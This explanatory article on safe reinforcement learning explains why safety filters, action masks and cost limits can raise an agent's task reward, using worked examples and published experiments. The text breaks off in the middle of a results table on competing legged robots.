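# When safety constraints improve an agent's task performance, and why

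## How can taking options away from an agent raise its score?

A safety constraint is any rule, filter, penalty or training signal that designers add to an artificial agent to keep it from harmful actions or states. Examples include a torque limit on a robot arm and training that makes a chatbot refuse to help with a crime. Engineers generally expect such limits to reduce performance. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the usual reasons in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*: the most effective motions may be the dangerous ones, and the limits can leave an agent too little room to explore.

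Their own experiments include a case in which a safety layer improved performance. In the hardest task, a simulated industrial robot arm has to strike an air-hockey puck into a goal without hitting the table or exceeding its joint limits. A standard learning algorithm could not learn this task without information about the constraints, but the arm learned to score with a safety layer that used that information. Researchers have reported comparable gains in text games and in agents built on language models, along with many cases in which the constraint only lowered reward.

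### Agents, policies and training budgets

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It chooses actions using a policy, which gives each available action a probability in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, or return.

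Rewards that arrive later usually count for a little less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The expected return of a policy π is then

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and E stands for the average over everything chance might do.

Safety experiments usually score safety separately from the task. In Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes in detail, one group of tasks rewards a robot for moving towards a target and separately records penalties for touching hazards or pushing them about. The task reward is what the agent earns for doing its task, excluding any separate safety score. A constraint "improves performance" only if it raises the task reward. Fewer collisions alone don't count, because they are the constraint's intended effect.

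An untrained agent does not know which actions earn reward, so it has to explore, trying some that turn out badly. Exploration uses up a limited training budget of steps, episodes or computing time. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call one method more sample-efficient than another if it reaches a higher reward after the same number of steps. On any realistic budget, the agent ends training with a decent policy, but not the best one available. Most of what follows depends on the gap between those two policies.

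### Five forms of constraint

The most direct way to take options away from an agent is a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to failure. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds that a good filter must also keep the agent out of states from which a later failure may be unavoidable. For example, a car moving at full speed a metre from a wall has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Filters suit limits that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance between vehicles.

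A cost limit works on averages instead. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a reinforcement learning problem in which expected safety costs must stay under a set limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, state the objective as

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_c(π) is the expected total cost of the policy, computed just as the return is but from costs, and d is the limit. With several kinds of cost there are several such conditions. The policies that meet all of them form the feasible set.

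A CMDP limits the average cost over many runs, so it can allow accidents on individual runs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process with a maximum temperature, which the controller may exceed on some runs if the average cost stays low enough. In the Safety Gymnasium experiments of *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the limit was a cost of 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps. Two of the competing algorithms earned better returns but broke the limit. Ranking the algorithms by return alone would have put those two ahead, so a claimed gain from a constrained method means little without evidence that the agent respected the constraint.

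Designers can also subtract the cost from the reward. The agent then maximises r − λc, where c is the cost of a step and λ, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe as a price, sets how much each unit of cost counts. Many algorithms adjust λ during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the cost limit and lowering it when the agent is below the limit. A penalty doesn't rule out any action, so the agent still has reason to take a harmful shortcut if the shortcut adds more reward than the penalty subtracts.

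A prior over actions steers the agent before it has any experience of its own. Mohan and colleagues use the term "side information" for knowledge that designers build into the learning process but that isn't part of the formal problem. For safety, this could be a language model's knowledge of social norms, which might make an agent in a text adventure less likely to try stealing from a shopkeeper, even though the action stays available.

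The last form, safety training, applies mostly to language models. Developers train the model further, on examples or feedback, until it declines harmful requests or avoids harmful actions unprompted. This changes the policy itself, so no separate component monitors the model afterwards. Worries about side effects are also most familiar with this form. Oh and colleagues mention a report that safety training degraded the reasoning of large models under some fine-tuning sequences.

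### The ceiling and the shortfall

There is a simple argument that none of this can help. Let Π be the set of all policies open to an agent, and let Π_C be the smaller set that a constraint permits. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, define the constrained problem as a search for the best policy within such a subset. Then

max J(π) over Π_C ≤ max J(π) over Π

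because the best permitted policy is also a member of the larger set. Taking options away can leave the maximum where it was or lower it. It cannot raise it.

The argument also applies to penalties, priors and safety training, which may not forbid any policy outright. The resulting policy is still in Π, so it cannot score higher on the original task reward than the best policy in Π. This holds only if the reward is the same with and without the constraint and the permitted policies are a subset of the original ones. A filter that reads a sensor the agent lacks can break the second condition by producing behaviour that no policy in Π could have produced. Any gain in that case is real, but it comes from the sensor's extra information.

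So how can a constrained agent score higher? The inequality compares the best policies in two sets, whereas an experiment compares the policies that two training runs actually found. Call the highest task reward that any permitted policy can earn the ceiling, and the gap between the ceiling and what the trained agent earns the shortfall. Then

score = ceiling − shortfall

and a constraint helps whenever it cuts the shortfall by more than it lowers the ceiling. Suppose that without the constraint the best possible policy would earn 10 and the trained agent earns 6, and that with the constraint the best permitted policy would earn 9 and the trained agent earns 8.

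| | Ceiling | Shortfall | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the constraint | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| With the constraint | 9 | 1 | 8 |

The constraint lowers the ceiling by one point and the shortfall by three, for a net gain of two. If both agents trained until their shortfalls reached zero, the unconstrained agent would win, 10 to 9. A gain of this kind therefore depends on the amount of training and may reverse with more. But if the constraint still allows at least one of the best policies, the ceiling stays at 10 and more training can at worst produce a tie.

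Learning theory has long divided error in a similar way. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet split a trained predictor's error into three parts: the best candidate in the chosen family may be imperfect, limited data may favour the wrong candidate, and the search may stop before it finds the candidate the data favour. The first part corresponds to the lower ceiling on an agent's score when options are removed, and the other two correspond to the agent's shortfall below that ceiling. A larger family reduces the first part, but it makes a wrong choice more likely and the search longer.

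Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of the same shape for agents that plan. Their agent has learned an imperfect model of its environment and picks whichever permitted policy looks best in that model. In words, the theorem is

loss ≤ (drop in the ceiling) + 2 × (the model's largest error about any permitted policy)

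where the loss is how far the chosen policy falls below the best policy of all. Shrinking the permitted set can only increase the first term and can only reduce the second. With fewer policies to choose from, there are fewer that look good in the model and do badly in reality.

They tested this on Lunar Lander, a simple simulated spacecraft. The agent learned a model from 40,000 recorded episodes and then optimised a policy inside the model, using policy networks of 1 to 2,000 hidden units. Larger networks kept improving performance in the model, but performance in the real environment began to fall after about 250 units. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, had earlier found the same pattern by shortening how far ahead an agent plans, which also reduces the number of policies it considers. On randomly generated problems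 with ten states and two actions, an intermediate horizon gave the best results. As the toy example would suggest, restriction helped less when there was more data, and the best horizon grew longer as the number of samples per state and action rose from 2 to 20.

These results show that the effect exists, but not that safety constraints produce it, because neither group chose its restrictions with safety in mind. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, and it concerns planning with a learned model, while many safety experiments use direct trial and error. A safety rule might lower the score by ruling out good policies and leaving the misleading ones, or by making the search harder. In a simulated task where a car pushes an object, the method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) cut the average safety cost from 245 to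 57, but the agent more or less stopped doing the task, and its task reward was slightly below zero.

### Where a gain can come from

Taking options away can reduce wasted exploration. An agent that cannot crash spends more of its training on attempts that teach it something about the task, and Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports that safety filters speed up learning for this reason. The constraint may also carry useful information, as it seems to in the air-hockey task, where the limits describe the table and the arm's reach. It can also stop the agent from exploiting a flawed reward by earning points without doing what the designers intended. Finally, examples written to teach caution can enrich the training data if they also exercise skills that ordinary tasks need.

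The remaining possibility is that the task score already counts safety failures. For instance, if a crash ends the episode and forfeits the rest of the reward, avoiding crashes is part of doing the task well. How far this holds depends on the task. Magliano and colleagues compared their method with an unconstrained agent on simpler tasks and concluded that the optimal policy is safe in some and unsafe in others. In a drone-tracking task and one version of planar air hockey, the unconstrained agent kept breaking the limits until the end of training and scored higher as a result.

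### Three meanings of "improved"

A constrained agent may learn faster, finish with a higher score, or do better at what its designers wanted. Papers report all three as improved performance, but an agent can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others.

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) discusses the same difficulty in measuring the benefit of earlier training on a related task. The survey separates the time an agent needs to reach a set level of performance from its final level, and warns that a method can do better on one measure and worse on another. Two agents can end at the same level after very different amounts of practice. The measured difference in speed depends on which level the experimenter chooses as the target. Comparing final levels requires training until learning has stopped, which may take prohibitively long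 and is often hard to confirm. If a chart ends while the unconstrained agent is still improving, it is evidence about learning speed but not about final performance.

Judging whether an agent does what its designers wanted requires a measure separate from its reward. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small grid-based tasks in which the agent sees a reward and the researchers also score it with a hidden performance function. The two agree in some tasks, but in others an agent can earn the maximum reward and still do badly on the performance function. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes one such task, in which a box blocks the direct path to a goal. Pushing the box into a corner is irreversible and brings a penalty that appears only in the performance function.

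A rule against pushing boxes into corners cannot raise the maximum visible reward an agent can earn. It can raise the hidden score of an agent that would otherwise have pushed a box into a corner, even if training is perfect both with and without the rule, because the unconstrained agent has learned to maximise the visible reward rather than the hidden score. The subset inequality also holds for the hidden score, but it guarantees only that the larger set contains a policy at least as good as any in the smaller set, and an agent that maximises the visible reward has no particular reason to find that policy.

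## How does blocking unsafe actions change the speed of learning?

An agent learns only from the states it reaches and the actions it tries, so a filter that blocks some actions changes the training data even when the learning algorithm stays the same. Fewer episodes end early in a crash, so more of the training takes place in the later stages of the task, where the reward often is. The agent also has fewer useless actions to try in each state.

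### A ten-step corridor

An agent in a hypothetical corridor has to advance through ten positions to earn a reward. At each position, it can choose from four actions, of which one advances, one waits and two end the episode. It earns nothing along the way, so at first it chooses at random.

Waiting leaves the agent where it was. All that matters at each position is whether it advances before it picks a fatal action, and with one action that advances and two that are fatal, the chance is 1/3. The chance of getting through the whole corridor is

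(1/3)¹⁰ = 1/59,049

or about one episode in 59,000. Half of the actions are fatal, so an episode lasts about two steps on average, and the agent needs some 118,000 steps to reach the reward once.

With the two fatal actions blocked, the agent chooses between advancing and waiting. Each advance takes two steps on average, and the agent reaches the reward after about 20 steps. Nearly all of this gain comes from episodes no longer ending early. If the two bad actions wasted a turn instead of ending the episode, the agent would advance on one step in four and need 40 steps, so blocking them would only halve the time.

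| The two bad actions | Average steps to the first reward |
| --- | --- |
| end the episode | 118,000 |
| waste a turn | 40 |
| are unavailable | 20 |

The 40-step figure also applies to a safety filter that lets the agent choose and then replaces a fatal action with waiting, because the agent still spends half its turns waiting. An action mask gives 20 steps because it removes the fatal actions before the agent chooses.

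The gap grows quickly with the length of the corridor. With three positions, the random agent needs 52 steps and the masked agent needs 6. Each further position roughly triples the random agent's steps but adds only two to the masked agent's. The agents also collect different data. In the ten-position corridor, the random agent gets past the fifth position in one episode out of 243, while the masked agent gets past it in every episode.

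The example assumes that the agent learns nothing from a fatal mistake, since a fatal action and waiting both earn zero. If each fatal action instead brought a penalty, and the agent never repeated one at the same position, it could fail at most 20 times and would reach the end within 420 steps on average. A filter therefore supplies information that the agent could have learned from at most 20 failures. In harder environments, the size of the penalty also matters. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, note that a low collision penalty can make an agent reckless and a high one can discourage it from exploring.

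### Sparse rewards and early endings

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues provided some of the early experimental evidence in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018). They built four simulated tasks in which an agent steers a ball or a spaceship inside an enclosure, and hitting the boundary ends the episode. In the two ball tasks, one in a single dimension and one in three, the agent follows a target that jumps every two seconds. The reward is up to one point per step and falls to zero when the ball is about a third of the enclosure's width from the target. The two spaceship tasks resemble the corridor in that the agent earns points only for reaching a fixed target, which is worth 1,000.

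Their safety layer corrects each action just before the agent carries it out. It uses a learned model of a safety signal, such as the ball's position, which has to stay below a limit C:

next signal ≈ current signal + g · a

Here a is the action and g measures how strongly the action moves the signal in the current state. If the predicted signal is above C, the layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings the signal back to C. Suppose the ball is at 0.85, the limit C is 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves the ball by 0.1. A proposed velocity of 1 would take the ball to 0.95, so the layer cuts the velocity to 0.5. The calculation takes a few lines of code.

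Dalal and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm on its own, with the safety layer, and with reward shaping, which here meant a penalty for coming near the walls. They ran each version ten times per task and, for reward shaping, used the best of six widths for the penalty zone. Once reinforcement learning began, the agents with the safety layer never hit a boundary. They also learned fastest and earned the highest returns in all four tasks.

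The safety layer gave a larger advantage when rewards were sparser. In the one-dimensional ball task, where the target can only be to one side or the other, the unaided agent reached a reasonable return. In three dimensions, only its best runs did. In the spaceship tasks, it never found a reasonable policy, while the agent with the safety layer learned quickly. Dalal and colleagues attribute this to the terminations. Each collision sent the spaceship back to a starting position far from the target, so the unaided agent rarely had a chance to find the reward.

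Reward shaping helped in the ball tasks but hurt performance in the spaceship tasks, where the returns were strongly negative. The original spaceship reward can't fall below zero, so those returns must include the shaping penalties and overstate how much task reward the agent lost. The agent still failed to learn the task.

Two features of the design favoured the safety layer. The ball's targets always appeared well inside the enclosure, so staying away from the walls barely interfered with reaching them. The layer's model was also trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, recorded before reinforcement learning began. Those episodes ended whenever a random action led to a violation, so the agent's record of no violations covers only the reinforcement learning phase. A stricter comparison would have given the other agents the same amount of extra experience.

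### Masks for actions that do nothing

Masking the two useless actions only halved the time in the corridor, but masking helps more when there are more useless actions. With 98 of them, an unmasked agent would need 1,000 steps instead of 40, while a masked agent would still need 20. Large strategy games have this problem because only a few of the many possible commands are legal at any moment.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compared a mask, which rules out illegal actions when the agent computes its action probabilities, with a negative reward for choosing one. Masking kept working well as the number of illegal actions grew, but the penalty did not, and agents trained with it sometimes struggled to earn any reward. Agents trained with the mask still behaved usefully after the researchers removed it, which suggests they had learned more than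 how to rely on it.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) identifies another drawback of training without a mask. A neural network uses many of the same internal features in different states, so training that lowers an action's probability where it is illegal can also lower it in states the agent has yet to visit, where the action may be legal and useful. For example, a game character that has repeatedly tried to open doors in rooms without any may be less likely to try in the first room that has one. The paper finds that this suppression can be exponential. Crashes might similarly make an agent too cautious where speed is safe, but the paper concerns illegal actions.

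A safety rule can remove a good policy, whereas masking an illegal action can't, because the action would have accomplished nothing. Chen (2023) points out in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* that some standard guarantees of finding the best policy require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A permanent ban breaks that condition. Chen applies the point to shielding, in which designers write safe behaviour as logical rules and make the agent follow them while it explores.

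Chen proposes bans that depend on how the agent reached a state. Suppose a robot's motor is likely to fail after two right turns in a row. A supervisor can forbid the second turn but still allow a right turn at the same place when the robot arrives by a different route. The robot can then collect data on turning right there without breaking the rule. This doesn't work for every rule. If the robot may turn right only after moving up twice in succession, it can never turn right in the two lowest rows of a grid.

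### When every step earns reward

An agent that earns reward at every step doesn't have to finish the task by luck before it can learn, which should weaken the corridor effect. Oh and colleagues used rewards of this kind in their Safety Gymnasium experiments, published in October 2025. In their Goal task, a simulated car earns reward for getting closer to a target and must not touch four pillars or the surrounding wall. In their Circle task, the car earns more the faster it drives around a circle and the closer it keeps to the line, again inside a wall. They trained each method five times from different random starting points and compared the methods after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

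The researchers tested two filters that use the same fallback policy, which they had trained to keep the car safe. The value-based filter uses a learned estimate of whether the car can still avoid failure, and it switches to the fallback policy when a proposed action looks unsafe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the simulated car can come to a safe stop.

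The rollout-based filter prevented every violation in both tasks. On Circle, the filtered agent learned much faster than the unfiltered agent and finished with a clearly higher return. On Goal, it learned only slightly faster, and the final returns were nearly identical. Oh and colleagues plausibly attribute this difference to the layout of the tasks. Driving faster around the circle earns more reward but makes hitting the wall more likely, so an unfiltered agent wastes many attempts. The shortest path to the goal often misses the obstacles anyway, so the filter has less to prevent.

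This account explains the value-based filter less well. That filter also reduced violations on Circle, but it brought no comparable speed-up in learning, and the agent's final return was about the same as without a filter. The filter may have let through too many crashes or blocked too many good moves. Oh and colleagues don't distinguish between these possibilities, so it is unclear how accurate a filter must be to speed up learning.

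A violation immediately ended the unfiltered agent's episode, so the agent lost any task reward it could have earned in the remaining steps. Part of the gain on Circle may come from avoiding that loss, rather than from learning to drive around the circle more efficiently. An unfiltered car that could continue after touching the wall would have been a useful additional baseline.

Preparing the filter also took far more experience than learning the task. The fallback policy trained for two million steps, 13 to 20 times the task budgets. Designers can reuse a filter for other tasks with the same car and hazards. But the unfiltered agent converged within 150,000 steps, so the filter can't save more than that on any one task, and designers would have to use it on at least 14 such tasks to save as many steps as its training took. The rollout-based filter also adds up to 100 simulated steps for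 each real one, and the budgets don't appear to include them. This may still be worthwhile for a physical robot, since simulated steps cost less than crashes.

### Filters that help with the task itself

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to plan a car's drift, a controlled slide through a bend. The agent chooses how sharply the car should turn and estimates the road's grip, while a separate controller operates the steering and the wheels. A safety filter predicts the car's path ten steps ahead and adjusts the planned turn if the car would stray too far.

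With the filter, the agent reached higher rewards in fewer episodes. In an 18-second test, its average heading error was 41.7% lower than that of the same agent without a filter, and its average distance from the path was 26% lower. But training took longer with the filter (19 hours and 15 minutes, compared with 16 hours and 43 minutes without it) because the computer had to solve an optimisation problem at every planning step.

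The filter is meant to keep the car within 1.5 metres of the path and within 0.2 radians of its direction. The reward depends on exactly those two errors, so a model that predicts and limits them helps drive the car as well as keep it safe. Early in training, the filter changed the agent's plans heavily, but the car still drifted far enough off course to end episodes early. Later the agent proposed better turns, the filter intervened less and the episodes grew longer. Zhou and colleagues do not report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

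An agent also has to learn how its filter behaves. If it trained without one, it may keep proposing the same unsafe action, and the repeated overrides can make a robot jerk back and forth, which engineers call chattering. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) observe that adding a filter only after training often reduces performance. They studied several ways of including the filter during training, in simulation and on a real Crazyflie drone, and found that this improved performance because the controller learned to account for the filter. This result favours training with a filter over adding one later, but it doesn't by itself show that an agent learns faster with a filter than with no filter at all.

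Other reported gains combine the filter's effect with that of unrelated changes. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score 45% above earlier methods of the same type on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games with 100,000 steps of practice in each. The 45% figure measures the combined effect of replacing forbidden actions with permitted ones, learning from recorded games, and using two schedules to control which data the agent sees and when.

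### Learning a limit while obeying it

In the experiments where a filter sped up learning, its designers had supplied the limit or trained a model of it beforehand. An agent that must discover the limit during training has more to learn. Oh and colleagues tested one such agent, using a CMDP algorithm called Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which learns about the limit only from the costs it incurs. On the Goal task, CPO had the most violations of any method. It also earned a much lower return than the unfiltered agent within 100,000 steps and caught up only after much longer training. The constraint may not be the only cause, because CPO used a different learning algorithm and smaller networks, with 64 units per layer instead of 256.

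Pham and colleagues had a person steer an agent to its target 500 times in a simple maze. They turned these runs into 7,228 examples of good actions and 15,994 of bad ones, and trained a network to tell them apart. When this network restricted a new agent's moves, the agent started and finished with higher rewards than an unrestricted one. Some of that gain came from avoiding the collision penalty, which was 10 points, as large as the bonus for reaching the target.

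Pham and colleagues then had the system learn its restrictions from scratch, alongside the task. Early on it had few examples and its restrictions were often wrong, so the researchers applied them only some of the time, and more often as the restrictions became more accurate. The benefit they emphasise came in versions where the network that set the restrictions received information about obstacles but the main policy did not. The constraint therefore also gave the agent information that the unrestricted agent lacked.

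Theorists have calculated how much extra data a strict safety limit can require. The sample complexity of a problem is the amount of experience an algorithm needs to return a policy within some error ε of the best one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves bounds for learners that can try any action in any state in a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves similar results for learners that must gather experience by acting. Both papers treat a relaxed problem, in which the final policy may violate the constraint by up to ε, and a strict one, in which it may not violate the constraint at all.

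For a problem with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the numbers of episodes that Liu and colleagues derive are, leaving out constants and logarithmic terms,

relaxed: S A H³ / ε²

strict: S A H⁵ / (ε² ζ²)

The Slater constant, ζ (zeta), is the gap between the cost limit and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. When ζ is small, even the safest policy only just meets the limit.

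The relaxed figure equals the known minimum for learning with no constraint. The strict figure is larger by a factor of H²/ζ², where H is the number of steps in an episode and ζ is the cost limit minus the cost of the safest policy. If an episode lasts 100 steps, the cost limit is 25 and the safest policy has a cost of 5, then ζ is 20 and the factor is 25. If the safest policy has a cost of 20 instead, ζ is 5 and the factor rises to 400.

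The learner needs the extra data because it must leave a safety margin. It can only estimate a policy's cost, so it has to aim slightly below the limit to be confident of meeting it. One way to create a margin of Δ is to use the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes, which can reduce the average reward by up to HΔ/ζ. To keep that loss below ε, the margin can be no wider than εζ/H, and the cost estimates must be at least that precise. The amount of data needed grows with the square of the precision, which produces the factor of H²/ζ².

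Vaswani and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the corresponding increase in samples on the hardest problems in their setting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) reports a similar dependence on ζ for agents that run indefinitely and maximise their average reward per step.

These results describe worst cases, so a cost limit could still speed up learning greatly on a particular problem such as the corridor. They also concern only the policy that the learner returns at the end. The learner may break the limit during training, so the data requirement for the strict problem doesn't include any extra data needed to avoid every accident along the way. Even so, the theory gives no general reason to expect a cost limit to speed up learning, because the worst-case data requirement stays the same in the relaxed problem and rises in the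 strict one.

Loosening a safety limit early in training might help if obeying it from the start slows an agent's learning. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*. In their example, a robot has obstacles between it and its goal. It may settle on a long detour if it strictly avoids them from the start, whereas if it learns the direct route first, it can later adjust that route to go around them.

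The ESB-CPO method adds an allowance to the cost limit. The allowance starts much larger than the limit and shrinks towards zero during training. On four simulated robot tasks, ESB-CPO matched or exceeded the returns of the other constrained algorithms, and by the end its costs were within the limit or very close to it. In a task where a drone flies in a circle, ESB-CPO's returns and costs were at first close to those of an unconstrained agent, and the costs then fell gradually to the limit.

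In another task, with a four-legged robot, Xu and colleagues set the limit close to the unconstrained agent's average cost. Some of the standard constrained algorithms still earned far less than the unconstrained agent, while ESB-CPO eventually reached a similar return. The limit can't have lowered the best achievable return enough to explain the gap, because the unconstrained agent's policy already came close to meeting it. The gap came from how those algorithms learned.

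ESB-CPO gains its speed by allowing more violations early in training. When Xu and colleagues removed the main part of this allowance in the drone task and a box-pushing task, returns fell and safety costs were slightly lower. Early violations are harmless in a simulator, but on a real drone they could mean the collisions that the limit was meant to prevent.

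## Does a safety filter lower the best score an agent can reach?

A filter that speeds up learning could still lower an agent's final score, because it may block an action that the best policy needs. Oh and colleagues, who ran the Goal and Circle experiments, also proved that an agent with an ideal filter can still reach the highest score possible for a policy that never fails. That score can be much lower than the best score possible when failures are allowed, and real filters fall short of the ideal.

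### Which states are safe

The theorem applies to otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning problems in which some states count as failures and the probability of ever reaching one must be exactly zero. Oh and colleagues call such a problem a safety-critical Markov decision process.

An agent can be outside the failure states and still be certain to enter one, like the car speeding towards a wall. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a test system that behaves like a cart on a track running from −1 to 1. The cart can speed up or brake at a rate of at most 1, so at speed v it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. At speed 1, it can just stop if the end of the track is 0.5 away, but it is bound to run off if the end is only 0.4 away.

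Oh and colleagues write Ω* for the largest set of states from which the agent can always avoid failure, however chance events turn out. For the cart, Ω* contains the states in which the stopping distance is no longer than the remaining track. From any state outside Ω*, every policy has some chance of failing. From a state in Ω*, an action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in Ω*. The policies that never fail are exactly those that choose only safe actions.

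A perfect safety filter meets two conditions in every state in Ω*:

- It always returns a safe action.
- If the proposed action is already safe, it returns that action unchanged.

A perfect filter lets the cart go at full speed and intervenes only at the last moment when braking still works. A filter that kept the cart very slow would also be safe, but it would violate the second condition.

### What the theorem claims

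We can treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action a in state s, the filter φ turns it into φ(s, a), and the agent receives the reward and next state that φ(s, a) produces. The agent needs no information about the filter and learns in an environment with slightly different rules. The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

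Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves Ω* during training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary problems also converges with the filter, because the filtered environment is an ordinary problem, provided the algorithm's usual conditions still hold, such as trying the available actions often enough. If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then running that policy through the same filter in the original task gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

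The proof of this last claim depends on what can come out of the filter. An unsafe action never does, and every safe action does whenever the agent proposes it, so the possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. In the safety-critical task, the best achievable value V of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the next state. In the filtered environment, the maximum runs over all proposals instead, with φ(s, a) in place of a on the right-hand side. Since the proposals produce exactly the safe actions, the two maxima cover the same options and the two equations are the same. With a discount factor below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best values agree in every state.

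Suppose an agent chooses once among actions A, B and C, worth 3, 5 and 9 points, and only C is unsafe.

| | Propose A | Propose B | Propose C | Best available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Perfect filter, replaces C with A | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Over-cautious filter, replaces B and C with A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The drop from 9 to 5 is unavoidable for any agent that never fails. The further drop to 3 comes from the caution built into the filter's design. By the theorem, a perfect filter eliminates this second drop.

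The cart's physics is simple enough to derive the best safe controller mathematically, so a filtered agent's score can be compared with the best safe score. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, that controller earned −219.37. An agent trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, through a filter built from the cart's true dynamics earned −219.40.

### What the theorem leaves out

Oh and colleagues summarise their result by saying that a sufficiently permissive filter "does not degrade asymptotic performance". This is true when the comparison is with the best safe policy, but the theorem doesn't limit how far that policy can score below the best policy overall. Since the safe policies are a subset of all policies, the best safe policy can't outscore the best policy overall. The filtered car still finished with a higher return than the unfiltered one on the Circle task, so its trained agent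 must have come closer to the best return it could reach.

"Asymptotic" means the result describes the limit of training. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work. A filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one can make learning harder, because it turns many different proposals into the same action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. For example, if the highest safe speed is 0.5, proposals of 0.6 and 0.9 produce the same motion and the same reward, so the agent can't tell from the reward that 0.6 was closer. The best safe policy is still available in the filtered environment, but the rewards may be less useful for finding it.

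Perfect filters are also hard to build. The standard way to compute Ω* exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and the cars in the Goal and Circle tasks had 72 and 40 observed quantities. Oh and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to approximate a perfect filter. For their value-based filter, they tried several thresholds for intervening and kept the one that best combined high return with few violations. The approximate filters worked well on these two tasks, but the experiments don't test the theorem.

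### Two robots and a touchdown line

A filter might lower an agent's score more when the agent faces an opponent, who could learn to exploit the filter's restrictions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original theorem's paper, extends the theorem to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

Wu and colleagues' result concerns Nash equilibria, pairs of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Each player has a perfect filter, and an action now counts as safe only if it is safe whatever the opponent does. They prove that an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game with both players restricted to safe policies. Suppose a player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter would leave that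 policy unchanged, so the player would also gain from the switch in the filtered game, and the original pair of policies would not be an equilibrium there.

The theorem covers only safe policies, and an unsafe one might score higher. A robot that would otherwise be certain to lose a race might do better with a sharp turn that wins half the time and takes it out of bounds the other half. A safe policy never takes that gamble, and the theorem gives no guarantee against an opponent that does.

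Wu and colleagues tested the idea with two simulated four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to reach the other's touchdown line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot that was closing in faster is considered at fault for a collision. Their method, Safety to Competence (S2C), first trains a filter against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the playing policy with that filter on and keeps it on during play.

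Of the four alternatives without a filter, one ended the training episode at each violation, one subtracted a penalty, one used CPO, and one used PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty to meet a limit on violations. Wu and colleagues also tested each robot with S2C's filter added only during play, making eight baselines. Every pair of methods played 3,900 games.

| Baseline training | Wins, no filter | Games without a violation, no filter | Wins, filter in play only | Games without a violation, filter in play only |
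| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ending the episode | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

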